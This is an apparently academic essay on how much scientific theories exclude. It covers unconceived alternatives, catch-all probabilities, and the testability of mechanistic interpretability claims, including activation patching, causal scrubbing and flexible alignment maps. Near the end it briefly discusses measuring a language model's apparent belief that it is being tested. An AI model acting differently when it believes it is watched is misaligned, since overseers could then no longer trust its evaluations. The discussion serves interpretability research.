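The ranking reverses, even though the forecasts and the weather are the same. We can't dismiss the new words just because we defined them with "if and only if". Someone who grew up with them could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan", so the two vocabularies have the same logical standing.

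One reply is that some properties, such as being rainy, mark real divisions in nature and others don't. Physicists may be able to find out which properties do, but until then we cannot be sure which false theory is closer to the truth. Tichý replied that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities, because what a possibility is depends partly on which other possibilities lie next to it. On that view, two groups of forecasters could see the same sky and make what seems to be the same forecast, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

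## Alternatives that nobody has thought of

Every comparison so far has involved hypotheses that somebody had already stated. We can compare Newton's theory of gravitation with Einstein's today, but nobody could in 1687, when Newton published his. In *Unended Quest*, Popper argued that this limits how well anyone can understand a theory, because a theory implies that its rivals are false and some of those rivals don't exist yet.

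### What Newton could not have known

Popper's argument runs as follows:

1. Einstein's theory belongs to the informative content of Newton's, so Newton's theory entails that Einstein's is false.
2. Newton could not have known this, because he could not have constructed Einstein's theory.
3. Physicists today are in the same position with respect to any future theory that contradicts and replaces the current ones.
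4. To understand a theory completely, we would have to know everything that follows from it.
5. So nobody ever completely understands a theory.

In lectures, Popper summed this up by saying that "we never know what we are talking about."

Logicians already knew that every theory has infinitely many consequences, but the usual proof makes this look like a trick. Let *t* be Newton's theory, let *a* be "there are no planets", let *b* be "there is exactly one planet", and so on. Newton's theory entails "*t* or *a*", "*t* or *b*" and every other statement of this form. David Miller gave Popper a short proof that none of these consequences entails another. If "*t* or *a*" entailed "*t* or *b*", then *a* alone would entail "*t* or *b*". Since *a* rules out *b*, *a* would have to entail *t*, but a theory of gravitation does not follow from the number of planets.

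Anyone can produce as many of these consequences as they like by counting, but will learn nothing about gravity from doing so. No such procedure leads from Newton's laws to "Einstein's theory is false".

Popper's second step is more convincing as a claim about which theories people can recognise as important than about which ones they can write down. Einstein's theory is a finite string of symbols, so someone who wrote out every possible statement in order would eventually reach it, provided their language was rich enough to express it. But they would have no way to tell that this string, unlike the billions before it, was worth testing.

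We can still test a theory without knowing everything it implies, because a test needs only one consequence at a time. Physicists tested Newton's theory for two centuries without knowing that it contradicted Einstein's. A new rival helps by showing which consequences to test. Newton's theory had always implied that clocks on a mountain and in a valley run at the same rate, but nobody had a reason to check this until Einstein's theory predicted a difference. Popper concluded that a theory's significance is partly logical and partly historical. Logic determines what follows from the theory, but how much of it people have noticed depends on the problems and rival theories of the day.

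### Infinite, impossible to survey, or incomplete

Three difficulties are easy to confuse. A hypothesis may exclude infinitely many things, nobody may be able to survey them all, and the truth may not be among the hypotheses people are considering.

An infinite class can be easy to survey. "The number of stars is even" excludes infinitely many answers, but we know they are exactly the odd numbers. The class of theories that contradict Newton's is harder to survey because some of those theories depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

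Being unable to list every alternative to a theory may do no harm. If a physicist is choosing between two theories and one of them is true, it doesn't matter how many unknown theories the true one contradicts. But a list of hypotheses can omit the true one even when the possibilities are few and familiar. A doctor who considers only flu and a cold will get the diagnosis wrong if the patient has malaria.

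The rest of this section is mostly about that last difficulty, because someone who compares the listed hypotheses perfectly can still end up believing a false one.

### The best of a bad lot

People often accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than the others they have considered. A detective who finds mud on the carpet might suspect the gardener or the butler, and decide that the gardener better explains the mud. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Bas van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*, objected that it can only pick the best of the explanations people have proposed, and that this "may well be the best of a bad lot." To believe the chosen explanation, we also need a reason to think that the truth is probably on the list, and comparing the listed explanations with each other doesn't give us one.

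One reply van Fraassen considered was that people may have a natural talent for thinking of the right hypotheses. He answered that evolution selected for traits that helped our ancestors survive, which is no reason to expect success with new theories about things they never dealt with. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga had suggested that God made us able to find the truth. Van Fraassen answered that this ability might help us tell love from lust but not help us find the truth about quarks.

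Scientists have to work on some theory, but they can do so without believing it. This answers another reply, that they may as well believe the best one. A forced choice reveals little about belief. Suppose a princess must open one of ten doors and knows there are tigers behind nine of them. If she opens the third, we can infer that she gave it at least a 1 in 10 chance of being safe, but not that she thought it was safe. Similarly, a physicist can spend a career on a theory in the hope of finding where it fails.

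A more modest defence is that being a good explanation makes a theory likely to be true. Van Fraassen responded that there are probably many theories, most of them never formulated, that explain the evidence as well as our best one. They disagree with one another, so most of them are false. If we know nothing else about our best theory, we should expect it to be false too. He said he thought he knew what was wrong with this argument, but held that it worked against his opponents on their own terms. The argument treats our best theory as a random draw from all these theories, which assumes that each deserves equal weight. That assumption needs as much defence here as it did when we measured the content of a claim about birds.

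Even if the truth is on the list, the best candidate may not be probable. Suppose we are 90% sure that one of six horses will win a race. If the favourite has a 25% chance and the other five have 13% each, the favourite is the best choice but will probably lose.

Stathis Psillos, defending inference to the best explanation, challenged van Fraassen to show that the truth is more likely to be off the list of hypotheses we have considered than on it. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues replied in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that van Fraassen only needs to ask for a reason to think it is on the list. This seems right, because he was questioning a rule that tells us to believe our theories, not trying to show that they are false.

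Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, argued that the objection, if serious, threatens every form of inference, and that it faults inference to the best explanation for failing to do something it was never meant to do. The objection does seem to apply more widely. For example, the theory that has survived the most severe tests is only the best of the theories that people have tested. Popper could accept this because he never claimed that such a theory was probably true. Anyone who does claim this still needs a reason to think that the true theory is probably among those tested.

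Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, built such a reason into the rule. His version lets us infer the best explanation only after we have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry. This would stop the detective from accusing the gardener before considering the other people who had a key. It is less clear how the rule helps in fundamental physics, where the true explanation may not be easily available to anyone.

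Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, rejected the assumption that justification comes from comparing rivals. If he is right, we can judge an explanation on its own merits and don't need a complete list of rivals. But the evidence for an explanation can look excellent until someone points out that another explanation fits it equally well, so rivals do seem relevant.

### Stanford's argument from history

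Van Fraassen's objection shows that the truth might be missing from the list. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have a poor record of finding the serious alternatives. His target was eliminative inference, in which we accept a theory because we have ruled out its competitors. The physicist Pierre Duhem raised an early version of this worry in 1906, in a passage that Wenmackers and Romeijn quote in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016). He pointed out that refuting the particle theory of light does not prove that light is a wave, because it might be something else.

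One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this theory, children resemble their parents because the parents' bodies helped produce the particles. Stanford argued that Darwin never seriously considered the alternative that parents and children resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Later biologists adopted theories of that kind, and Darwin's evidence would have supported them about as well as it supported his own theory.

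Brigandt (2007), in *Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp*, describes Stanford's general argument as a new induction over the history of science. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that were equally well supported by the evidence they had, so today's scientists are probably doing the same. An older argument holds that our theories are probably false because most past theories were. Stanford's argument is about theorists instead, so it still applies to geneticists even though modern genetics is very different from Darwin's theory.

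Stanford thought that this problem arises mainly for fundamental theories about things remote from experience, and that in some inquiries people can think of every possibility.

In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Samuel Ruhmkorff objected that the history shows at most that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, not that any exist now. Someone who often overlooks their keys can't conclude that the keys are on the table, only that failing to see them there is weak evidence that they are elsewhere. Critics have also pointed out that a scientific community may think of alternatives that each of its members would have missed alone.

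How much we learn from failing to find a rival depends on how hard people have looked. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argued that it depends on social and historical facts, such as how the scientific community is organised and how long the theory has been around. We can illustrate this with made-up numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious rival exists. If it does, an open and well-funded community has an 80% chance of finding it within a century. After a century without success, the probability that a rival exists is

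0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 1/6, or about 17%.

If there is a 50% chance that a rival exists, and the community had only a 10% chance of finding it, then failing to find one lowers the probability that it exists to only about 47%. Stanford's historical cases can therefore be useful, because they suggest that the chance of finding a rival has often been low.

It is also unclear which alternatives should count. We can always produce a new rival by adding an untestable detail to an old theory, but nobody worries about such rivals. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* argues that nobody has precisely defined a relevant unconceived alternative. Without a definition, we can't say how often scientists have missed one.

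*Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* (2016) applies Stanford's reasoning to philosophy. If past failures to think of alternatives count against scientific theories, similar failures in the history of philosophy should count against philosophical positions, including Stanford's own. A follower of Stanford could accept this and hold the position less firmly, but could not then tell scientists that they must share it.

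### Reserving probability for the unknown

We can make any list of hypotheses complete by adding a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. But then we have to decide how probable the catch-all is.

Suppose two listed hypotheses, A and B, have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. These add up to 1, which leaves nothing for any other possibility. If we reserve 0.3 for the catch-all, A and B share the remaining 0.7 in the same proportion as before. A gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and B gets 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

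A is still nine times as probable as B, and would be for any reserve below 1. If we reserved 0.6, A would have 0.36 and B would have 0.04. We would then think A was probably false, though still far more likely than B to be true.

We can't derive the 0.3 from the evidence, because Bayesian calculations require each hypothesis to give the evidence a definite probability, and the catch-all doesn't. The statistician George Barnard made this point in a discussion published in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard* (Mayo, 2014) reproduces in part. He asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given the hypothesis "something else", and answered that we do not know.

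The problem gets worse as evidence comes in. Suppose we start with probabilities of 0.63 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.3 for the catch-all, and then observe something that has a probability of 0.2 if A is true and 0.6 if B is true. The table shows the updated probabilities for three guesses at the observation's probability if the catch-all is true.

| Guess for the catch-all | A | B | Catch-all | A compared with B |
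|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 3 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 3 to 1 |

The observation either raises the probability of A from 0.63 to 0.75 or lowers it to 0.27, depending on the guess. But everyone who starts with these numbers agrees that A is now three times as probable as B.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who took part in the same discussion, accepted that the probability of evidence under "something else" is vague. He thought the catch-all was still workable as long as we can honestly call it improbable. Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, said he meant his probabilities to hold only if the truth was on the list of hypotheses. Barnard replied that probabilities based on different lists aren't comparable. Two experimenters might consider different alternatives and each find a probability of 1/3 that a penny is fair, yet they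 would have no reason to act alike. Egon Pearson suggested, apparently in jest, that Bayesians know at the start that their probabilities are conditional but forget this when they reach the answer.

If Stanford is right, we might at least be able to estimate from history how large the reserve should be. Ruhmkorff worked out the consequences in a later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. Suppose there is probably an unknown theory at least as plausible as our best one. The catch-all should then be at least as probable as our best theory. If each has a probability of 0.3 and we refute all the other listed theories, both rise to 0.5. Eliminating rivals can never raise our best theory above 0.5, because we can't refute a theory that nobody has stated.

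Ruhmkorff thought that people might be free to choose from a range of values for the catch-all. He compared scientists to masons who die before their cathedral is finished, since it may take generations of failed attempts to extend a list before there is evidence that it was complete. Some researchers may also work better if they believe their theories. That could be a good reason for researchers to be optimistic, but it doesn't help an outsider decide how far to trust what they publish.

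### Reporting only ratios

The table suggests comparing the listed hypotheses with each other without saying how probable each one is overall. Salmon (1990) recommended this in *The Appraisal of Theories*. He called the probability of evidence under the catch-all "utterly intractable" because calculating it would require predicting the future history of science. When we divide one theory's probability by another's, the catch-all terms cancel out.

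A hypothesis can beat its rivals by a huge margin and still be wrong. Wenmackers and Romeijn give the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, for a clean kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, for a dirty one. The evidence therefore favours a dirty kitchen by more than 3 million to 1.

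The inspector then wonders whether her test strips were contaminated. If they were, five positive results were certain, so the evidence favours contamination over a dirty kitchen by 3,125 to 1. The earlier ratio of 3 million to 1 is still correct, but both of the explanations it compared fit the results poorly.

The result was improbable on both of the original hypotheses, which gave the inspector a reason to look for a third. But a low probability is not a reliable warning. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a million if the coin is fair, and that is no reason to doubt the coin. A low probability becomes suspicious when we can imagine another kind of explanation that would make the result much more likely.

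Salmon's own example is Galileo's discovery, by telescope, that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. A full set was impossible in Ptolemy's system and certain in Copernicus's, but it was also certain in Tycho Brahe's, in which the Sun circles a stationary Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Anyone who knew only the first two systems would have thought the phases proved that the Earth moves.

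### Keeping a reserve

If the inspector had set aside some probability for "something else" at the start, she would not have become nearly certain that the kitchen was dirty. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend including this catch-all but leaving its probability as an unspecified number between 0 and 1. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, we take its probability out of the catch-all's share and recalculate what the old evidence implies. They suggest that people can ordinarily ignore the catch-all and treat their conclusions as conditional on the list of hypotheses, then bring it back when they need to add a new one.

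The philosopher John Earman worried that a reserve of probability for theories nobody has thought of would run out. If we start with 0.3 and give 0.2 to the next theory, only 0.1 remains for all later ones, so a revolutionary theory that arrives late would begin with almost no chance. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never fixing the size of the reserve. As a result, they can't give any hypothesis a definite overall probability, only ratios between the probabilities of the listed ones.

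Even if the catch-all is improbable, as Savage assures us, it may not be safe to ignore. Suppose the inspector had thought there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the strips were contaminated, and had divided the rest equally between a clean kitchen and a dirty one. After five positive results, contamination would be about six times as probable as a dirty kitchen. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) discusses this kind of error. Ignoring an improbable catch-all is harmless when a listed hypothesis makes the evidence fairly probable, but not when the evidence is very surprising on every listed hypothesis.

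### Fixing the problem and the outcome space

Unknown rivals affect a hypothesis's content less than its probability. A new hypothesis about a die roll can lower the probability of every existing hypothesis, but it doesn't change how many results "it is even" excludes. So we can say how much a hypothesis excludes, relative to a stated problem, without having thought of all its alternatives.

The outcome space may leave out some possible results. Savage's example was the question "What is the melting point of californium?", which seems to allow any temperature as an answer. Californium might instead turn straight into gas, or soften gradually as glass does. Savage said that we can still calculate how probable each temperature is on the assumption that there is a melting point. This is a sensible answer to the question as asked, but if that assumption is false, an experimenter who records only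 temperatures might never discover it.

The food inspector ran into a similar problem. She had described her results as "five infected dishes", which assumed that the strips worked. Once she suspected the strips, she had to redescribe the same results as "five positive tests". The second description would have been safer from the start, because it is neutral between all three hypotheses. No description is neutral between all possible hypotheses, but one that stays close to what the instruments showed will need revising less often.

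### Proving that a list is complete

Occasionally we can show that a list of hypotheses leaves out no alternative. The easiest way is to list a hypothesis and its denial, since one of them must be true. Ruhmkorff pointed out that this achieves little, because the denial is usually too vague to test. For example, "The Earth moves round the Sun" predicts, given the distances involved, that nearby stars will shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Its denial makes no definite prediction about the shift, because it covers too many different arrangements.

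He found the same problem in the study of human origins. The options that humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both, or not at all cover every possibility. But as genetic data accumulated, researchers moved on to hypotheses about how much different populations had interbred, and in what proportions. The four options didn't distinguish between those hypotheses.

A more useful proof starts from an assumption that limits the possibilities. For example, suppose that two bodies attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and that nothing else acts on them. We can prove that the path of one relative to the other must be a circle, an ellipse, a parabola, a hyperbola or a straight line. If the assumption is true, an astronomer who has ruled out all but one of these has found the shape of the path. The slow turning of Mercury's orbit shows that the assumption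 is not exactly true of Mercury.

The proof therefore replaces a vague worry about unknown theories with a definite assumption, and how much this helps depends on how well people can test that assumption. Astronomers can look for other bodies and measure their pull, but they can't rule out a better theory of gravitation. When people have built the system themselves, as with a very small neural network, they know all its parts and can sometimes list nearly every explanation of a chosen kind.

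## What a mechanistic explanation of a network excludes

Most mechanistic explanations of a network assign steps of an algorithm to groups of units, and so exclude certain results of experiments on those units. To find out which results they exclude, we work out what the algorithm would output if a step had produced a different value.

These claims concern only the network. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes the model, not the phenomenon it predicts. A complete account of how a network forecasts rain would not exclude any pattern of rainfall.

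### Swapping values between two inputs

The standard test is the interchange intervention, which uses activation patching. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, but replace the chosen units' activations with those from another input, the source. They then run the algorithm on the base with the chosen variable set to its value for the source, and compare its output with the network's.

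Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that a certain group of units carries the sum of the first two. We can test this by running the network on a base input of 1, 2, 3 while setting those units to the values they take on a source input of 4, 5, 6. If the claim is true, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. The claim therefore excludes every other output, including 6, which we would see if the units did nothing.

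Researchers repeat this swap for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm produce the same output.

### Exclusive-or, calculated in two ways

The exclusive-or of two inputs A and B is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two ways to calculate it are the not-both algorithm ("A or B, and not both") and the either-alone algorithm ("A without B, or B without A").

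We can build a tiny network for each, using units that replace negative sums with zero:

- The difference network has one hidden unit that calculates A − B and another that calculates B − A. Its output is their sum. The A − B unit is active only when A is 1 and B is 0, so it carries "A without B".
- The sum network has one hidden unit that calculates A + B and another that calculates A + B − 1. Its output is the value of the A + B unit minus twice the value of the other. The A + B − 1 unit is active only when both inputs are 1, so it carries "not both", with zero meaning true.

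Both networks give exactly the same outputs for all four inputs, so nobody could tell them apart without looking inside.

Suppose a network computes exclusive-or, but we don't know how. One researcher claims that a certain group of units carries "not both", as part of the not-both algorithm. Another claims that the same group carries "A without B", as part of the either-alone algorithm. There are four possible bases and four sources, which makes 16 experiments. In the table, "10" means A = 1 and B = 0, and each entry gives the prediction of the not-both claim, followed by that of the either-alone claim.

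| Base | Source 00 | Source 01 | Source 10 | Source 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 01 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 10 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 11 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The claims agree on 10 experiments and differ on 6. For example, with base 11 and source 00, the not-both algorithm takes "A or B" from the base and "not both" from the source. Both are true, so it outputs 1. The either-alone algorithm takes "B without A" from the base and "A without B" from the source. Both are false, so it outputs 0.

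We can run this experiment on the tiny networks by hand. In the difference network, we set the A − B unit to its value for 00, which is 0. The B − A unit is also 0 on the base input, so the output is 0 and the not-both claim is false of the A − B unit. In the sum network, we set the A + B − 1 unit to 0 while the A + B unit stays at 2. The output is then 2. We count this as 1 because it is above 0.5, so the either-alone claim is false of the A + B − 1 unit.

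Each of the 16 results can be 0 or 1, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible tables of results. If we take these as the outcome space, each researcher's claim permits one table and excludes 65,535. The behavioural claim, that the network computes exclusive-or, fixes only the four entries where the base and the source are the same input. In those cases the swap replaces every value with itself, so the result is the network's ordinary output. The other 12 entries are left open, so the claim permits 2¹² = 4,096 tables and excludes 61,440.

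Both researchers' tables have the correct four entries for ordinary behaviour, so each researcher's claim forbids everything that the behavioural claim forbids and more. Each therefore ranks above the behavioural claim by inclusion. Inclusion cannot rank the two claims against each other, because each permits a table that the other forbids. Grünbaum described the same situation for Newton's theory and Einstein's, but here anyone can list the experiments that would decide between the two claims.

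A researcher can add content by naming more units. If the not-both claim also specifies which units carry "A or B", experimenters can choose a separate source for each group. This allows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 experiments, and the fuller claim predicts the result of each.

### Causal abstraction and imperfect scores

The general theory behind these tests is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out for neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). In the theory's simplest form, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if we can assign each of the algorithm's variables a separate group of units, so that intervening on a variable always has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on its units. Some units may belong to no variable.

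Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an algorithm abstracts the network exactly if the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, and otherwise approximately, to the degree the score indicates.

The degree is hard to interpret without knowing how well a false claim would score. The not-both claim is wrong about what the A − B unit of the difference network does, but it still correctly predicts 10 of the 16 experiments, or 62.5%. Either claim would score higher on a unit that did nothing. The output would then always be the correct answer for the base, which is what each claim predicts in 11 experiments, or about 69%. We learn more by running only the six experiments on which the two claims disagree, because a network that fits one claim perfectly then scores 100% for that claim and 0% for the other.

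An approximate claim also excludes less than an exact one. "At least 14 of the 16 results match the not-both algorithm" permits 137 tables instead of one. "At least 10 match" permits 14,893, including the table that the either-alone claim predicts. Neither approximate claim outranks "the network computes exclusive-or" by inclusion, because the tolerated errors might occur in the network's ordinary behaviour. If nobody states a threshold in advance, an approximate claim excludes no particular table.

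### Replacements that should change nothing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a related method called causal scrubbing in 2022. They treat a hypothesis as a list of activation replacements that should not change the network's output. If a group of units carries only "not both", then its activations for 00, 01 and 10 should be interchangeable, because "not both" is true of all three inputs. If some units play no part, researchers should be able to replace their activations with those for any input. They make such replacements at random across the whole network and check whether its average performance drops.

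In the exclusive-or example, the not-both claim implies that 10 of the 16 swaps leave the output unchanged. Four of those have the same base and source, so only the other six test the claim. On the A − B unit of the difference network, three of the six change the output, which refutes the claim.

Read this way, the claim about a single group has less content. It fixes 10 entries of the table and permits 2⁶ = 64 tables, because it makes no prediction about swaps that change the value of "not both". A group of units that does nothing would pass every test. We can catch this by scrubbing the rest of the network too. If the group does nothing, the other units must be computing exclusive-or by themselves. Under the not-both algorithm, they would carry only "A or B", so replacing their activations for 11 with those for 01 should leave the output unchanged. But if they compute exclusive-or, the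 replacement changes the output from 0 to 1.

### A map that can match anything

So far each variable has had its own units, but a network may spread a variable across many units. If one unit carries *x* + *y* and another carries *x* − *y*, neither carries *x* alone, but half their sum is *x*. To swap *x* between two inputs, we translate the activations into new coordinates, one of which is *x*, make the swap there, and translate back. Sutter and colleagues call this translation an alignment map. It has to be reversible, and in practice researchers train it to make the network match the algorithm as closely as possible.

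Most researchers have allowed only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as we like. They proved that a suitable map then always exists, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
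2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output results from some setting of the activations.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

They summarise the result by saying that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Given the fifth assumption, the theorem covers any algorithm for a task the network already performs.

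A simplified version of the proof works for exclusive-or. Take a network whose hidden layer has a different state for each of the four inputs, and suppose we want it to match the not-both algorithm:

1. Number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4. Choose a map that translates their hidden states into (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4).
2. Declare that the first coordinate carries "not both", which is true for 1, 2 and 3 and false for 4.
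3. Consider the swap with base 11 and source 00. It replaces the first coordinate of (4, 4) with 1, which gives (1, 4). No ordinary input produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden state it translates back into. The algorithm predicts 1, so we choose an unused state from which the network outputs 1.
4. Do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs.

The network now matches the not-both algorithm in all 16 experiments. We could have matched it to the either-alone algorithm by reading the first coordinate as "A without B" and choosing different hidden states in steps 3 and 4. We could choose every entry except the four in which base and source are the same, and those are correct because the network computes exclusive-or.

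The original claim, about named units, permitted one table. The claim "there is some map under which the network runs the not-both algorithm" permits the same 4,096 tables as the behavioural claim, because it is compatible with any result of swapping those units as long as the network computes exclusive-or. The corresponding claim for the rival algorithm permits the same tables. The 12 predictions that made the original claims informative are now free choices for whoever builds the map, much as each digit of the parameter *b* could store another label in the sine family.

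The two tiny networks violate the second assumption. In the difference network, both hidden units are 0 for 00 and for 11. "Not both" is true of 00 and false of 11, so no map, however complicated, can read it off those units. The sum network has the same hidden state for 01 and 10, so no map can read "A without B" off that layer. A network that discards information can therefore rule out some algorithms under every possible map.

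Larger networks seem to discard less information. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption when their weights are random and rounding is ignored. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same hidden state.

### What flexible maps did in practice

A proof that a map exists doesn't guarantee that a computer can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. In one task, a network receives two pairs of items and decides whether both pairs match or both fail to match. The obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the answers. Where a trained three-layer network seemed to carry out this algorithm depended on the kind of map used. Linear maps fitted the algorithm much worse at the third layer than at earlier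 ones, while non-linear maps fitted it nearly perfectly at every layer. The most complex map scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

They found the same with Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Kristi is giving a mango away and the only other person is Juana, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver was the first or second person named. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size tested, including sizes that couldn't do the task even after full training. The largest model began to succeed at the task about 3,000 steps into its training, but the most complex map scored close to 100% at every stage. The score for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

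These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. If a map matches the algorithm to a network that can't do the task, the map itself must perform some of the computation.

One algorithm for the matching task failed with every type of map, scoring about 50%. It copies the first item and does everything else in one step. Sutter and colleagues suspected that their maps were too small. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on them, but with 1.28 million examples it never got above 55%, even on the training data.

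The maps could memorise, so the choice of test data matters. In the main language experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When a further experiment used new names as well, no map worked on the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

This suggests that fixing a particular map can recover some content. The claim that some map exists forbids very little, but a fixed map makes definite predictions about inputs that weren't used to train it. By Worrall's rule about evidence, a match counts for little if researchers adjusted the map to produce it, and for more if the map could have failed. But the random models passed the test on new sentences and failed only on new names, so the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in the right way, which may not be obvious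 beforehand.

Sutter and colleagues concluded that causal abstraction is not enough without an assumption about how networks encode information. They recommended linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant information is encoded linearly. Otherwise researchers have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no agreed way to do so. Researchers faced the same problem in an earlier debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable off a network's activations, and never settled it.

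The inclusion ranking explains why the trade-off exists. Every assignment of variables to units is a linear map, and every reversible linear map is a reversible map. So naming the units forbids the most, claiming that some linear map works forbids less, and claiming that some reversible map works forbids the least. Allowing more maps can only raise the best achievable score and lower the content, just as ellipses fit more orbits than circles do. But high content doesn't make the linear assumption true. Some language models appear to encode the days of the week on a circle, for example, and someone who insists on too simple a map may reject a correct explanation.

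### Explanations in words

Some explanations of networks are ordinary sentences, such as "the model is planning to end the line with 'rabbit'". It is often unclear which experimental results a sentence like this excludes.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* to a method from the AI company Anthropic. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short English description. Another copy, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

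A description can pass this test by identifying an activation, even if it describes the activation incorrectly. Suppose the verbaliser always writes "planning a rhyme" for a state that only marks the end of a line. The reconstructor can learn which state goes with those words, and the round trip will succeed. A failed round trip would show that the words contained too little information, not that they were false, so no result of this test could refute the claim about planning.

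Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment on a Claude model that had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The explanation was that the model first activates a "Texas" feature and then uses it to reach "Austin". Researchers replaced that feature with a "California" feature, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had still answered "Austin", that would have counted against the explanation. The test has a weakness, because the researchers found the features in a substitute model trained to imitate the original. But they took the answer from the original model, so their prediction could still have failed.

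Anthropic's researchers also tested the verbal explanations with interventions. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The claim that this state affects the rhyme excludes the possibility that such a change would have no effect, and the claim passed this test.

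A stronger description of a network needs a stronger test. For example, researchers described a model as believing it was being tested. They made prompts more realistic, among other changes, and their measure of this belief moved as they expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that registers artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. Separating the two descriptions would require cases where they predict different results, such as an artificial-looking prompt that clearly comes from a real user. Until someone specifies such a case, "believes it is being tested" excludes no more than "responds to artificial-looking prompts" does.

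### Falsifiability and Precision

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability. They hold that a valid mechanistic explanation must concern the network and not the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, trace an unbroken chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false.

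They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Both exclusive-or algorithms are behaviourally faithful to the difference network, but only the either-alone algorithm is explanatorily faithful to it. The result about flexible maps is a problem for the definition of explanatory faithfulness, because whether the steps match can depend on which maps we allow.

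Falsifiability is a weak requirement, because a claim meets it by forbidding a single result. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the physicist David Deutsch's example of a Greek myth that explains winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter whenever her daughter is in the underworld. The myth is falsifiable, and false, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. But we could replace Demeter with another goddess without changing any prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to be hard to vary. They score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the known data, minus a penalty for complexity, and count it as hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. An explanation with an idle detail fails this test because deleting the detail raises the score, so the measure penalises some of the additions that ranking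 by inclusion rewards.

Their nearest equivalent to Popper's content is a score called Precision:

Prec(E) = the average of log P(x | E) over possible data x

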